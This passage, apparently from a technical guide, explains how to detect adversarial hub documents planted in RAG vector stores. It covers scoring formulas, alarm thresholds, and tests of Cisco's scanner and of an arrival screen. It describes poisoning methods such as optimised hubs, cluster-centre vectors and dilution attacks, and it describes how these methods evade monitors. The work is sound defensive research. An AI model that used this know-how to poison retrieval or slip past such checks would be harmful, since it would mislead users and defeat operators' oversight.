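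Pathak and Sharma also use the formula to score documents already in the store, but first remove the document being scored from the calculation. Otherwise, that document could itself be the k-th result for some sentinels, or could have raised the threshold by ranking higher. Removing it lets them score old and new documents on the same terms.

### Measuring spread across groups

Ideally, a defender would measure how often a document is retrieved for queries unrelated to it, but that would require judging the relevance of every document to every query. Measuring how a document's retrievals are spread across topics is a substitute that takes less work.

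Divide the test queries into n groups, and let p_g be the share of a document's hits that come from group g. Habler and colleagues define spread as the normalised entropy of these shares:

spread(d) = −Σ_g p_g log p_g / log n.

Groups without hits add nothing to the sum. The result is 0 when all the hits come from one group and 1 when they are spread evenly across all groups.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, runs in the other direction. Sort the shares from smallest to largest, and let c_j be the sum of the first j of them. Then

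Gini(d) = (n + 1 − 2 Σ_j c_j) / n.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all groups have equal shares of the document's hits and (n − 1)/n when one of the n groups has all of them, so with ten groups it cannot exceed 0.9. Here it describes a single document, whereas the Gini coefficient that Sinha and colleagues report compares all the documents in a collection and describes the search system as a whole.

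Suppose a store has 10,000 documents, each search returns ten results, and the monitor runs 1,000 queries in ten equal groups. There are 10,000 places to fill, so the average document has one hit. Four documents stand out:

| Document | Hits | Hit rate | Spread (entropy) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 in every group | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 90 in one group | 9% | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 in every group | 1% | 1 | 0 |
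| D | 10 in each of six groups | 6% | 0.78 | 0.4 |

For D, each of the six nonzero shares is 1/6, so the entropy is log 6 / log 10, or 0.78. In sorted order, the shares are four zeros followed by six values of 1/6. Their running totals add up to 3.5, so the Gini coefficient is (11 − 2 × 3.5)/10 = 0.4.

A is the planted page that appears for queries about holidays, passwords and invoices, and any of the scores would flag it. C has the same spread and Gini coefficient as A but appears for only one query in a hundred. It could be a staff directory that occasionally matches a question from each department. A monitor that ranked documents by spread alone would rank this harmless page equal to A, the worst hub in the store.

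Hit rate alone has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show whether a document's hits come from one subject or many. It ranks B above D, but B may be the holiday policy, which should appear for 90 of the 100 questions about leave. D is harder to explain because it appears for six unrelated subjects. A document with nine hits in every group would have the same 9% hit rate as B.

Multiplying hit rate by spread gives 0.30 for A, 0.047 for D and 0.01 for C, which is a reasonable order. But B gets 0, and its scores in the table would be the same if it were a planted page of false leave rules. Detecting a topic-specific hub therefore requires a test within its own topic.

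Habler and colleagues instead add the signals, with a weight of 0.3 for spread and 1.0 for the hit-rate score. In their tests, universal hubs had a spread of 0.92 and hubs aimed at a single subject had a spread of 0.06.

#### How the grouping changes the score

Spread also depends on how finely the monitor divides the queries. Suppose it splits each of the ten groups into ten smaller ones, so that "leave" becomes holidays, sick pay, parental leave and seven others. If B's 90 hits fall evenly across the ten new groups, its spread rises from 0 to log 10 / log 100, or 0.5. C still has ten hits in ten groups, but there are now 100 groups, so its spread falls from 1 to 0.5. Spread then no longer distinguishes B, which is retrieved often for one subject, from C, which is retrieved once for each of ten subjects.

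Chang and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared whole search systems. They grouped about 101,000 real queries by topic to avoid penalising a system for often returning a good document within its own subject. SPLADE distributed its results most evenly under one overall measure, but Mono-T5 was the most even when they averaged over 5,000 topic groups. The comparison also changed when they varied the number of groups, and when they grouped the queries by shared words instead of embeddings.

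Unequal groups cause a further problem, because the algorithm that Habler and colleagues publish calculates spread from raw hit counts, and K-means often produces clusters of very different sizes. If one of ten groups held 910 of the 1,000 queries and the other nine held ten each, a page that appeared for every query would have a spread of only 0.22. Computing a hit rate within each group and then taking the entropy of those rates would raise the score to 1. Their Gini coefficient already uses rates for each group, so it avoids this distortion.

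### Stability under small changes

Habler and colleagues also test whether a document keeps its hits when the queries move slightly. They add random noise to each query embedding, rescale it to its normal length, and run the search again. The score is

stability(d) = average hits with noise / original hits.

If each query is moved slightly in any direction, a page near the middle of many queries should keep most of its hits, because the queries stay close to it. An ordinary page should lose more of its hits. To save time, the scanner tests only the top 200 candidates from the hit-rate stage.

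By default, the scanner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the query's embedding. For a vector of length 1 with 512 numbers, this changes the query only slightly, leaving it with a cosine of about 0.98 with the original. Habler and colleagues used 0.15 in their evaluation, however. Taken at face value, this lowers the cosine to about 0.28 and leaves little of the original question.

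Under that heavier noise, the hit counts of hubs built by step-by-step optimisation changed by less than 4%, while those of hubs built by averaging document embeddings changed by up to 68%. Habler and colleagues take this as evidence that the stability test catches the averaged hubs. But they also treat high stability as a sign of a hub, which would make the averaged hubs look less suspicious. A document with low stability can therefore still be poisoned, although high stability may be additional evidence of poisoning.

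Random noise is also a crude substitute for a reworded question. Running real rewordings and averaging them as described above would test the changes users make.

### How many test queries are enough

A monitor that samples queries can miss a document altogether. If a document appears for a fraction p of all queries, the chance that it appears for none of s random test queries is

(1 − p)^s.

*On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression to bound the risk of overlooking a hub. If a document is retrieved for 0.1% of queries, the chance that it appears for none of 1,000 test queries is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

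| True hit rate | Expected hits in 1,000 queries | Chance of no hit in 1,000 | Chance of no hit in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.19% | 1.9 | 15% | Below 0.01% |
| 1% | 10 | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |

The third row is the average hit rate estimated in the last section for GASLITE's passages on models that use cosine similarity. About one in seven of these passages would not be retrieved at all in 1,000 queries, but a universal hub like document A would be retrieved almost immediately.

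A high hit count in one sample of queries is also not enough to call a document unusual. Suppose all 10,000 documents in the worked example were equally popular, with a true hit rate of 0.1% each. Chance alone would give about 37 of them five or more hits in 1,000 queries. A planted document with a true hit rate of 0.5% would be hard to distinguish from them.

Spread is even less reliable when hits are few. With ten groups, a document with three hits cannot score above 0.48, even if the three queries are unrelated. If ten hits fall into ten equal groups at random, the expected spread is 0.77, almost the same as document D's. Document C's pattern of one hit in each group would be rare in real data. It is safer to compute spread only for documents with a few dozen hits, or to run more queries for promising candidates.

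Dong and colleagues work out how large a sample has to be to rank a hub correctly. For the case where only the first result counts, let p₁ be the hub's hit rate and p₂ the rate of its closest rival in a collection of n items. The hub will have at least as many hits as every other item, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, if the number of sampled queries is at least

2 ln n / (√p₁ − √p₂)².

In a collection of 10,000 items, about 300 queries are enough to separate a hit rate of 30% from one of 9%, while separating 1% from 0.25% takes about 7,400 queries. The number of queries needed to find a hub depends on how far its hit rate exceeds those of the most popular legitimate documents, so a moderately broad planted document takes many more queries to find than a universal one.

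Their method first searches with a small random sample and keeps the items that appear most often, then compares only those candidates with the whole collection. On a data set with very strong hubs, it found all of the top ten with a 2% sample. On one with weaker hubs, it found about eight of the ten with a 10% sample.

Pathak and Sharma ranked documents by the screening score h(d) and by how often each was retrieved across the complete set of queries. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical. With the 5,571 sentinels, which covered about half of the queries, the correlation was 0.77. It rose to 0.92 with 8,000 sentinels and 0.98 when the sentinels covered every query.

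The 0.77 probably understates how well the score finds hubs. With about 10,200 queries and 100,000 documents, the average document had roughly one hit in the full count. Most of the ranking is therefore of documents with zero, one or two hits, whose order is largely luck and matters little to a defender.

The 0.98 shows only that the shortcut through stored thresholds reproduces a full count over the same queries. If those queries leave out a subject that users ask about, both methods miss it.

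### Which result list to count

In a system with hybrid search (keywords plus embeddings) and reranking, the language model receives only the final list, so a monitor should count how often each document appears in that list. Counting after the embedding search alone can flag documents that never reach the model and miss documents that reach it through keyword matches.

Thornton's experiments show how much the later steps can change. He planted pairs of documents among 67,941 posts from a forum on computer security and tried 50 attacks. An attack counted as successful in retrieval if both documents reached the top five for the target query. With embedding search alone, 38% did. Thornton then combined the two searches as

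score = α × (embedding score) + (1 − α) × (keyword score),

after scaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query. At α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, none of the 50 pairs got through. A monitor that watched only the embedding search would have recorded hits for documents that users of the combined system never received.

Keyword search does not always have this effect. When Thornton optimised the documents for both searches, 20 to 44% of the pairs got through, though in a much smaller store of 2,000 documents. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, every pair got through with or without keyword search, and the planted documents also appeared for an average of 92 to 100% of the harmless queries. These last figures are rough because he used only five harmless queries for each scenario, but they indicate very broad hubs that the combined search did not remove.

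A reranker can move a planted page up or down the list, but it can only choose from the candidates it receives. Chang and colleagues compared a keyword search with versions in which a stronger model reranked its top 100 results. Reranking lowered the Gini coefficient across documents from 0.47 to between 0.44 and 0.45. One of the rerankers scored 0.40 when it searched the whole collection alone. The reranked lists thus kept much of the unevenness of the first search. This test counted all 100 candidates and weighted them by rank, so reranking could change only their weights. In a system that passes on ten results, the reranker also decides which documents are included.

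Habler and colleagues' scanner can count hits after both steps. The earlier counts are also worth keeping, because a document that is a hub only in the embedding search may have been tuned for embeddings. If a system uses only keyword search, the scanner switches off its spread and stability scores, because both need query embeddings.

Screening a new document is harder in such a system. Pathak and Sharma's score compares only embedding similarities, and the stored threshold τ_j is one of these. In a combined search like Thornton's, a new document can change the scaling of every other document's score, so the operator can't use a fixed threshold to determine whether the new document would enter the top-k. The operator would have to add the document to a test copy of the index and run the full search for every sentinel, which takes far more computation than comparing two numbers.

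## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Someone must choose a cut-off before a monitor's scores can trigger an alarm. There are four common ways to choose one, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Rule | A document sets off the alarm when | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Robust z-score | Its hit rate is, say, more than 5 typical deviations above the median | Most documents are legitimate, and their hit rates vary |
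| Percentile or alert budget | It is among the top 1%, or the top 1,000 | There are no more planted documents than places on the review list |
| Fixed score | Its score exceeds a set number, such as 10 | A score means the same in every store |
| Calibrated cut-off | Its score exceeds a value that only, say, 1% of known legitimate documents exceed | Those documents are clean and resemble the ones the monitor will check |

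### The robust z-score

An ordinary z-score gives a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Hubs raise both the mean and the standard deviation, which lowers their own z-scores. Suppose nine documents have 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 60 hits. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 17.4, so the document with 60 hits has a z-score of only 2.8.

The robust version uses the median, here 5, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. The nine distances are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 55, so the MAD is 2. The formula is

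z(d) = (h(d) − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where h(d) is the document's hit rate or hit count. For the document with 60 hits it gives 55/2.97, or 18.5. Habler and colleagues treat documents that score above 5 as potential threats.

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. Some software, such as the Python library statsmodels, divides the MAD by 0.6745 instead, which has the same effect.

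### When most documents have no hits

The formula breaks down in a large store. Habler and colleagues ran their scanner on a million web passages from the MS MARCO collection, with 20 results per query. A scan with their usual 10,000 queries would return only 200,000 results. Even if every result were a different passage, 80% of the passages would have no hits. The median would then be 0. Since most passages would have exactly the median number of hits, the MAD would also be 0, and the formula would divide by zero.

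Smaller stores can have the same problem. In the *HypRAG* test on 100,000 passages, the average passage had 0.7 hits. If hits fell at random, about half of the passages would have none. In fact, 62%, 74% or 97% had none, depending on the embedding model, so the median and the MAD were zero for all three models.

Running more queries has limited benefit because many documents would still get no hits. If hits were random and each query returned 20 results, it would take about 35,000 queries for half the documents in a collection of one million to get at least one hit. Real hits concentrate on fewer documents, so the true number would be higher.

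Habler and colleagues describe their z-scores as numerically stable, but their paper does not explain what the scanner does when the MAD is zero. It gave finite scores for the MS MARCO passages, so it presumably substitutes some other number. The choice matters a great deal, as general-purpose anomaly detectors show:

- **No score.** *MAD-Based Robust Scores*, a documentation page for one such detector, warns that the scores are undefined when the MAD is zero and that the detector may flag nothing. It could then miss even a universal hub.
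- **A tiny constant.** According to Rubix ML's *Robust Z-Score*, that machine-learning library adds 0.000000001 to the MAD. A document with one hit in 10,000 queries would then score about 100,000, far above the library's default threshold of 3.5. The monitor could flag up to 200,000 documents in the million-passage example.
- **The standard deviation.** The open-source detector anomalyx falls back on this, which brings back the distortion that the MAD was meant to avoid. If 200,000 hits fell at random on a million documents, the standard deviation would be about 0.45 hits. A single hub with 4,000 hits would raise it to about 4. A document with 20 hits would go from 45 standard deviations above the median to 5.

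Pathak and Sharma use a floor instead. They calculate robust z-scores within each topic and never let the divisor fall below 1/n, where n is the number of sentinels in the topic. The same remedy works for a whole store with M test queries:

z(d) = (h(d) − median) / max(1.4826 × MAD, 1/M).

One hit gives a hit rate of 1/M, so when the median and the MAD are both zero, the z-score is the number of hits. Pathak and Sharma's results fit this. With 5,571 sentinels, hit rates of 0.0007, 0.0011 and 0.0029 are about 4, 6 and 16 hits, and the robust z-scores in the paper are also 4, 6 and 16.

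The floor prevents absurd scores, but a threshold of 5 then means "more than five hits". If the operator doubled the number of queries, a typical document's hits and score would both double, although its true hit rate had not changed. The operator would have to reset the threshold whenever the number of queries changed.

### Why normal-curve odds mislead

Hit counts are not normally distributed. They cannot fall below zero, most are at or near zero, and a few are very large. Skewness, which is 0 for a normal distribution, ranged from 17 to 141 for the three models in the *HypRAG* test. The MAD describes typical documents in the middle of the distribution and does not reflect how long the tail is. Habler and colleagues note that a z-score of 6 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 500 million in a normal distribution, but that figure does not apply to hit counts, so a score of 6 is weaker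 evidence that a document was planted than it suggests.

High scores can be far more common than the normal curve predicts. Before Pathak and Sharma planted anything in their store of 100,000 documents, at least half of the 1,000 most widely retrieved had a robust z-score of about 6 or more. That is at least 1 document in 200, whereas the normal curve predicts 1 in 500 million.

A z-score can still be useful for ranking documents, but the operator has to count how many legitimate documents reach a given score to find out how rare that score is.

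### Percentiles, alert budgets and fixed scores

A percentile rule requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Habler and colleagues' scanner labels a document high risk if its score is at or above the 99th percentile, and medium risk if it is between the 98th and 99th. Because these labels depend only on how a document ranks against the others, a store of a million documents would have about 10,000 labeled high risk and another 10,000 labeled medium risk, even if nobody had ever attacked it.

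An alert budget applies the same rule but starts from the reviewers' time. If staff can read 1,000 documents, they read the 1,000 with the highest scores. This keeps the workload predictable and adapts to any store or embedding model. But if an attacker plants 2,000 hubs, the reviewers can find at most half of them in one round. In a large store, many documents also tie at two or three hits, so the monitor needs a way to choose among them. Weighting hits by rank or similarity, as described in the last section, would break most ties.

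A fixed threshold, if set correctly, avoids both problems because it flags nothing in a clean store and every poisoned document in a badly poisoned one. Habler and colleagues suggest investigating any document with a combined score above 10. Of their million unpoisoned MS MARCO passages, 99% scored below about 2.3 and 99.9% below about 5, and no passage on the review list reached 10. Their planted hubs scored between 13 and 17.

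The hit counts on either side of this gap are not directly comparable, because the planted hubs were in other collections, of about 5,000 items each. With 10,000 queries and 20 results per query, the average item in such a collection has 40 hits, while the average MS MARCO passage has 0.2. Fifty hits would be unremarkable in the smaller collections but 250 times the average in MS MARCO. Habler and colleagues did not plant hubs among the MS MARCO passages, so their test shows that a cut-off of 10 would have produced no false alarms there, but not how many hubs it would have caught.

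The right cut-off also depends on the scanner's settings. In two of the small collections, planted hubs had z-scores above 20. The combined score adds other signals to the fully weighted z-score, so it should be at least as high, but it was only 13 to 17. The scanner can rescale each signal before adding them, which may explain the difference. An operator who copied the cut-off of 10 without the same scaling would be using a different rule.

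### Calibrating on legitimate documents

The fourth rule starts with the false-positive rate the operator will accept. The operator scores a sample of documents known to be legitimate and sets the cut-off so that only, say, 1% of them exceed it. Pathak and Sharma did this with 5,000 randomly chosen documents and then froze the cut-off. They kept these documents separate from the test documents, since tuning on those would have made the cut-off look better than it was. On 2,000 other random documents, it gave 24 false alarms, or 1.2%.

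The sample size limits how low a rate the operator can aim for. With 5,000 documents and a target of 1%, about 50 documents lie above the cut-off. Chance typically changes this count by about seven, so the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. With a target of 0.1%, only five documents lie above the cut-off, and the true rate could easily be half or double the target.

#### Leave-one-out scoring

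Calibration documents usually come from the store. Pathak and Sharma remove each stored document from the calculation before scoring it, a method called leave-one-out scoring. Without this step, and with k at 10, a stored document in tenth place would only equal the threshold for a hit and not get one, while a new document in the same place would.

Across all the documents in a store, one in ten hits is a tenth-place result, so stored documents would appear about 10% less widely retrieved than identical new ones. A cut-off based on the stored documents would therefore be slightly too low.

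#### What a cut-off of 0.0007 means

Pathak and Sharma's calibrated cut-off was a hit rate of 0.0007, or about four of the 5,571 sentinel queries. The average document in their store of 100,000 would have 5,571 × 10 / 100,000, or about 0.56 hits, so the alarm goes off at roughly seven times the average. It is unclear whether the alarm takes four hits or five, because a document that scores exactly at the cut-off is admitted in the paper's text but held back in its pseudocode.

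A universal hub would get far more than four hits from these sentinels. If it appeared for 20% of queries, it would get about 1,100. Even a document with a hit rate of 0.19%, the average estimated earlier for GASLITE's passages, would get about 11.

Chance strongly affects whether a document near the cut-off is flagged. A planted document with a true hit rate of 0.0007 would get four or more hits from a random set of 5,571 queries only about 55% of the time. Legitimate documents vary in the same way, so a page that passes with one set of sentinels may fail with another. More sentinels would reduce this effect, but the operator would need to recalibrate.

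### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how rare poisoned documents are. Suppose a store of a million documents contains ten poisoned ones, and staff review the top-scoring 0.1%, which is 1,000 documents. If all ten are among them, recall is perfect and the false-positive rate is just under 0.1%, but only 1% of the documents staff read are poisoned. At two minutes per document, the review takes about 33 hours.

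Published precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, can therefore be much higher than an operator should expect. Habler and colleagues reported 90% precision at a budget of 0.2% in two of their small collections, where reviewers would have read ten items and found nine planted hubs. But each collection had ten planted items among roughly 5,000, about 200 times the share in the million-document example.

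Screening documents as they arrive spreads the reviews over time. If 1,000 documents arrive each day and the false-positive rate is 1%, the monitor holds back about ten legitimate documents a day, or 3,650 a year. If ten planted documents also arrive that year and the monitor stops all of them, about one alarm in 366 is real. Reviewers can manage ten documents a day, but they would find a poisoned one only about once every five weeks and might start to approve everything out of habit.

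A daily alert budget of 0.1% would reduce the number of flagged documents to one a day. But it would hold back one document even on days without an attack, and if ten planted documents arrived together, it would let nine through. A fixed or calibrated cut-off suits screening better because it allows the number of alarms to rise when an attack begins.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the share of poisoned documents. In the million-document example, that is 0.001%. Such a low rate is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%, the operator would have to run the monitor on a random sample of about 300,000 legitimate documents and get no false alarms.

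A second check can make a long list of alarms manageable. In their blog post, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning each flagged document for malicious content. Having a language model read 1,000 documents costs a thousandth as much as having it read a million of similar length. Such a scan is more likely to spot a hidden instruction than a false bank account number in an otherwise normal page.

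### When poison shifts the baseline

All these rules except a fixed score compare a document with other documents, so an attacker can change the comparison by adding enough documents. Pathak and Sharma call this a dilution attack. In the earlier example of nine documents, with a median of 5 and a MAD of 2, a document with 20 hits would score 5.1 and set off an alarm with a threshold of 5. If the attacker adds four such documents and the other counts stay the same, the median rises to 7 and the MAD to 4. Each of the four then scores only 2.2, and the score of the document with 60 hits falls from 18.5 to 8.9.

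The median is hard to distort, since an attacker can't move it to an arbitrary value until planted documents make up half of the store. In a large store where most documents have no hits, it stays at zero until then. High percentiles are much easier to distort. Suppose an operator calibrates on a sample in which 2% of the documents are undetected hubs, and sets the cut-off so that 1% of the sample exceeds it. The cut-off then falls in the middle of the hubs' hit counts, and half of the hubs pass as legitimate.

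Chang, Habler and Narajala write that the median and MAD gave consistent results across different degrees of contamination. The results in Habler and colleagues' paper are less consistent than that. They measured the AUC of the z-score as the planted share of five collections rose:

| Collection | Up to 2% planted | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO (photographs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
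| Food-101 (photographs of food) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| PubMed (medical abstracts) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| CodeSearchNet (computer code) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

When planted items shift the baseline, a fixed z-score cut-off can miss hubs, but the shift cannot by itself lower the AUC. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting the same median from every hit rate and dividing by the same MAD doesn't change that order, however distorted the median and MAD are. Habler and colleagues attribute the decline in AUC to this shift, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

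A more likely cause is that the planted documents crowd one another out. In a collection of 5,000 items, a 30% share is 1,500 planted documents, which compete for 20 places per query. Some would be retrieved often and others rarely or never. Those rarely retrieved would score no higher than ordinary legitimate documents, which would lower the AUC. If so, the low figures for code and medicine partly reflect planted documents that users would rarely see. Recall weighted by each document's hits would better measure the remaining danger.

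Habler and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to plant 10 to 30% of the documents, and suggest that simpler checks, such as an alarm for surges in uploads, would detect it. That is reasonable for a large store, but in a new knowledge base with 200 pages, 10% is only 20 uploads.

As a remedy, Pathak and Sharma's design takes the cut-off from an external baseline that changes slowly. An operator could keep a reference set of documents from trusted authors outside the live index and calibrate on that set alone. A flood of uploads would then not change the cut-off. Pathak and Sharma do not report testing this baseline against a dilution attack.

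A fixed cut-off also goes out of date. If the store doubled to 200,000 documents, the average number of hits per document would fall from 0.56 to 0.28, and a cut-off of four hits would be about 14 times the average instead of seven. The monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the planted documents that are retrieved only moderately widely. The operator therefore has to recalibrate as the store grows, using documents whose origin someone has checked.

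The similarity threshold for each sentinel comes from the live index, so poison already in the index can raise it even when the baseline is external. If ten planted documents fill a sentinel's top ten, a new document must be more similar to the sentinel than at least one of them to register a hit, and later poison can therefore go undetected. Pathak and Sharma computed these thresholds on a clean store. An operator who starts screening an existing store should first scan it for hubs.

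## Scanning a whole index and screening new documents

An operator can search for hubs among the documents already in a store, or check each new document before users can retrieve it. Cisco's open-source Adversarial Hubness Detector (HubScan), released in February 2026, scans existing stores. A system that Pathak and Sharma described in June 2026 screens new documents. An operator can also count hits while people use the system.

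### How Cisco's scanner works

A scan has five steps:

1. The scanner loads the embeddings and the index from a vector database or search library (it supports FAISS, Pinecone, Qdrant and Weaviate).
2. It picks test queries, usually half random documents and half cluster centres.
3. It runs each query and gives every document in the results a hit, weighted by rank and similarity.
4. Several detectors score each document.
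5. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the documents.

Habler and colleagues list these default weights:

| Signal | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust z-score | 1.0 | Far more hits than the median document |
| Topic score | 0.5 | Unusually many hits within one topic |
| Cross-media penalty | 0.5 | Unusually many hits from another medium, such as text queries that return one picture |
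| Spread | 0.3 | Hits from many groups of queries |
| Stability | 0.2 | Hits that survive small changes to the queries |

Another detector looks for near-identical documents, since an attacker may plant several copies of a hub, and adjusts their scores based on the number of copies. It gives less weight to large groups of duplicates because they are often template text, so an attacker might get the same reduction by planting enough copies.

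The weights are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of each signal. Spread runs from 0 to 1, so it can add at most 0.3 points to the combined score. If the z-score is unscaled and above 20, spread could only change the order of documents with nearly equal scores. The scanner can optionally rescale every signal to between 0 and 1, but the planted hubs' combined scores of 13 to 17 are too high to have been rescaled this way, since the maximum would be 2.5. The code is public, so an operator can check the scaling before changing the weights.

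### Tests on universal hubs

Habler and colleagues planted universal hubs in three collections of about 5,000 items each. To make a hub, they took 200 sample queries and moved an embedding, over 1,000 small steps, to wherever its total similarity to those queries was highest. They then counted how many hubs appeared among the highest-scoring items:

| Collection | Hubs planted | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
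|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (photographs of food) | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 |
| Food-101 | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 |
| MS-COCO (photographs) | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 9 |
| MS-COCO | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10 |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 5 | 5 (0.1%) | 5 |

Recall on the photographs was therefore 90% at a review budget of 0.2% and 100% at 0.4%, but half of the items reviewed at 0.4% were legitimate.

The FiQA result is weaker evidence about real text than it seems, because the optimisation changed the embedding directly rather than the text. Real planted texts usually reach far fewer queries, so they should be harder to find.

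On Food-101, Habler and colleagues also tested the scanner with fewer signals:

| Signals used | Hubs among the top 5 | Hubs among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit count only | 4 | 8 |
| Hit count and spread | 5 | 10 |
| Full set | Not reported | 9 |

With ten hubs and a budget of about five items, recall cannot exceed 50%, so hit count and spread together did as well as any detector could. The paper also says that a 0.1% budget caught all the planted hubs, which is impossible for the two photograph collections. It says every hub ranked above the 99.8th percentile, but its results table shows that one hub in each photograph collection missed the top ten. The figures in the tables above are the ones to use.

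Adding spread to hit count moved two more hubs into the top ten. The full set of signals found one fewer hub than those two alone. A difference of one hub out of ten could be chance, but the test provides no evidence that the extra signals help against universal hubs.

### The stability score

One of those extra signals, stability, appears to work in the wrong direction. Habler and colleagues credit the stability detector with catching the unstable hubs made by averaging document embeddings, yet the scanner treats high stability as suspicious. At the default weight, an averaged hub that loses 68% of its hits has a stability of 0.32, which adds 0.06 to its combined score, while an optimised hub that keeps 96% of its hits gains 0.19. The scanner would therefore rank the averaged hub lower than an optimised one with the same hits and spread.

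The paper reports how much the averaged hubs' hits changed, but not how many of these hubs the scanner found. The scanner may well find them through their hit counts. To find them through instability, it would have to flag unusually low scores as well as high ones. That could also flag ordinary popular documents, since Chang, Habler and Narajala expect normal documents to drift in and out of the results as queries change. Until someone tests this, an operator could reasonably set the instability weight to zero.

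### When the test queries miss the hubs

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler scan against much larger attacks in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. They drew test queries from about 0.1% of the stored documents in each cluster and counted how often each document appeared in the results. They took the median count among documents with at least one hit, so the median could not be zero, and deleted every document with more than twice the median.

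They tried the scan against two attacks. In one, the attacker copies the store's embeddings, sorts them into clusters and plants vectors at the cluster centres. In the other, the attacker never sees the store. Instead, the attacker collects questions from public data sets, embeds them with the same model and plants vectors at the centres of those clusters. The table gives the share of all top-ten places that planted vectors held before and after the scan:

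| Collection | Planted near documents | Planted near questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% → 7% | 93% → 92% |
| MS MARCO | 55% → 1.5% | 39% → 17% |
| Natural Questions | 53% → 1.6% | 81% → 68% |

The scan nearly eliminated the hubs planted near documents but missed most of those planted near questions. Like the planted page at (3, 1, 1, 1) in the earlier example, the missed hubs appear in results for users' questions but seldom for test queries made from documents.

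SeCon-RAG, an existing defence that flags vectors too close to a cluster centre, had the same weakness, although its check runs no queries. When Li, Zhou and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA with 10,000 clusters, it caught 98.3% of the vectors planted near documents but 13.5% of those planted near questions.

Cisco's usual mix of random documents and cluster centres also comes entirely from the stored documents, so it may have the same blind spot. Its scanner accepts real queries, and these results are a strong reason to supply them. The queries don't have to come from the company's own users. Public questions should often be enough, since they worked for the attacker.

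These attacks assume more access than most, because the attacker writes vectors straight into the store, or into a ready-made data set that the operator downloads, and can attach any text to them. An operator who computes every embedding from the text would block such vectors. In the main tests, the planted vectors made up about 1% of the store, which for MS MARCO means tens of thousands of vectors. The figures above are for Contriever, an unusually vulnerable model.

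### Screening documents on arrival

Pathak and Sharma apply a similar count before a document enters the index, using the screening score described earlier. If the document would enter the top ten for a larger share of sentinels than the cut-off allows, the system quarantines it for a person to review. Otherwise the system adds it to the index.

In their test, with 5,571 sentinels that the attacker had not used, the screen caught all 24 universal hubs and held back about 1% of ordinary documents. As in Cisco's test, these hubs were embeddings with no corresponding text. When Pathak and Sharma turned hubs aimed at single topics into strings of words, average recall was 91%.

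#### Keeping the thresholds current

Each sentinel needs an up-to-date threshold, which is the similarity of its tenth-best document. To avoid comparing every sentinel with the whole store after every upload, Pathak and Sharma keep a list of each sentinel's 50 most similar documents. The tenth sets the threshold, and the 40 below it are spares.

When a document enters the index, the system inserts it into any list where it scores higher than the lowest entry. If it lands in the top ten, the old ninth entry moves down to tenth and the threshold rises. When a document is deleted, the system removes it from the lists and the entries below it move up. The system searches the whole store again only if a list has fewer than ten entries left.

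That should rarely happen if deletions are random. A typical list would fall below ten only after about 80% of the store had been deleted, though with thousands of sentinels some lists would run short earlier. But if a company removed a whole subject at once, such as the manuals for a retired product, many lists on that subject could run short together.

Pathak and Sharma tested 200 random insertions and deletions at each of several store sizes. The updated thresholds exactly matched those from a full recalculation. Each update took about 0.7 milliseconds for an insertion and 0.1 for a deletion, whether the store held 10,000 documents or 80,000. The time for a full recalculation rose from 0.56 to 4.2 seconds as the store grew.

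*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that changing the embedding model silently invalidates every earlier similarity, and recommends storing the model and version alongside each vector. After such a change, the operator of a screen would also have to embed the sentinels again, rebuild every list and recalibrate the cut-off.

#### Added time and approximate search

On a laptop, the median times for one document were:

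| Step | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Computing the embedding | 26.4 |
| Scoring against the sentinels | 0.18 |
| Updating the thresholds | 0.72 |
| Adding the document to the index | 2.0 |

The two middle rows show the time spent on screening, about 3.1% of the total. That share is small mainly because computing an embedding on a laptop is slow. If the operator imports existing embeddings, screening accounts for about 31% of the remaining time. With eight threads adding documents at once, screening reduced throughput by 29%, from 4,951 documents a second to 3,523. The lower rate is still more than fast enough for most knowledge bases.

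Large systems usually use approximate search, which saves time by skipping most of the store but occasionally misses a close match. Pathak and Sharma recalculated the thresholds with an approximate index that found 93 to 96% of the true top ten. This changed 72 (1.2%) of the decisions to admit or quarantine a document. None of the 72 involved a planted hub, and 58 involved legitimate hubs, many of which score close to the cut-off.

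### Counting hits in live traffic

A live system already runs a search for every question, so it can record which documents appear. The operator does not have to guess what users will ask, and can count how often each document appears in the final list that reaches the language model. But the count still has to allow for repeated questions.

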